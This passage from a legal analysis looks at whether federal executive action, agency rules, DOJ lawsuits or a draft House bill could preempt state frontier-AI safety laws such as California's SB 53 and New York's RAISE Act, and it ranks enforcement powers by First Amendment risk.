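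The order can't displace a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, and so do regulations that Congress has authorized an agency to make. A president's instructions override state law only if they rest on such authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to obey President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners.

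The FCC's standard would threaten SB 53 most directly, since both concern reports about models. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and a court would look for statutory language extending that power to the biological risks of AI. The FTC's statement matters less, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to change their models' answers.

According to NT Lakis' *President Trump Directs DOJ to Challenge State AI Regulation*, the task force can sue on the ground that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce" or conflict with federal rules. *Ross* makes the commerce argument difficult, at least against New York. The conflict argument requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state's, and there are hardly any federal rules on frontier safety.

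The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, but it did join a case against Colorado. xAI sued on 9 April over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the department joined about two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). That argument has no obvious application to a law about pathogens and cyberattacks. Commerce's list was due on 11 March and still hadn't appeared when Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

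A lawsuit can weaken or delay a state AI law without a final ruling, as happened in Colorado. A court paused enforcement there, and a bill in the legislature removed several duties and delayed the law to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

### How Congress might treat the states

Congress can override state law whenever it regulates interstate commerce, so a federal statute is a much bigger threat to SB 53 than the order is. The three leading frontier bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A bipartisan House draft would instead bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

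Under that draft, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be unenforceable for three years. California's unfair competition law would be more likely to survive preemption because it applies to all businesses. But the attorney general could no longer base a case on a breach of SB 53 and would have to show that Tarn's launch was unfair or misleading.

### The safest power, and the weakest

| Power | Main constitutional risk | What makes it safer |
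|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Compelled speech | Asking for facts about the product |
| Fine after a breach | Punishing protected speech | Penalizing lies and broken safety duties |
| Injunction | Prior restraint by a court | Enforcing one specific duty after a hearing |
| Prior approval | Prior restraint by an official | Capability tests, short deadlines and quick court review |

A duty to disclose plain facts is the safest of the four. California lost the AB 587 case because it asked for companies' views on political subjects, and it could have avoided much of the problem by asking for less. Fines are the next safest, particularly for false statements, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that deceives its customers.

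An injunction holding Tarn to its own framework would be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one based on a judge's view of the danger. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise of confidentiality, partly because the papers had chosen to make it. Tarn would answer that the state forced it to write a framework, but Tarn chose to include the promise that an outside laboratory would provide confirmation.

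Requiring prior approval carries the most constitutional risk, though a well-drafted federal law could survive a court challenge. The largest objection is based on the First Amendment, and it would no longer apply if courts decided that releasing a model isn't speech.

This ranking matches the state laws quite closely. California and New York kept disclosure and fines but dropped the shutdown and release rules that a lab would have the most reason to challenge. Critics of SB 1047 argued that it would censor both weights and outputs, an objection that Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls "quite weak". Still, legal caution can explain only part of the outcome, since Newsom and Hochul both gave other reasons and the industry lobbied hard in both states.
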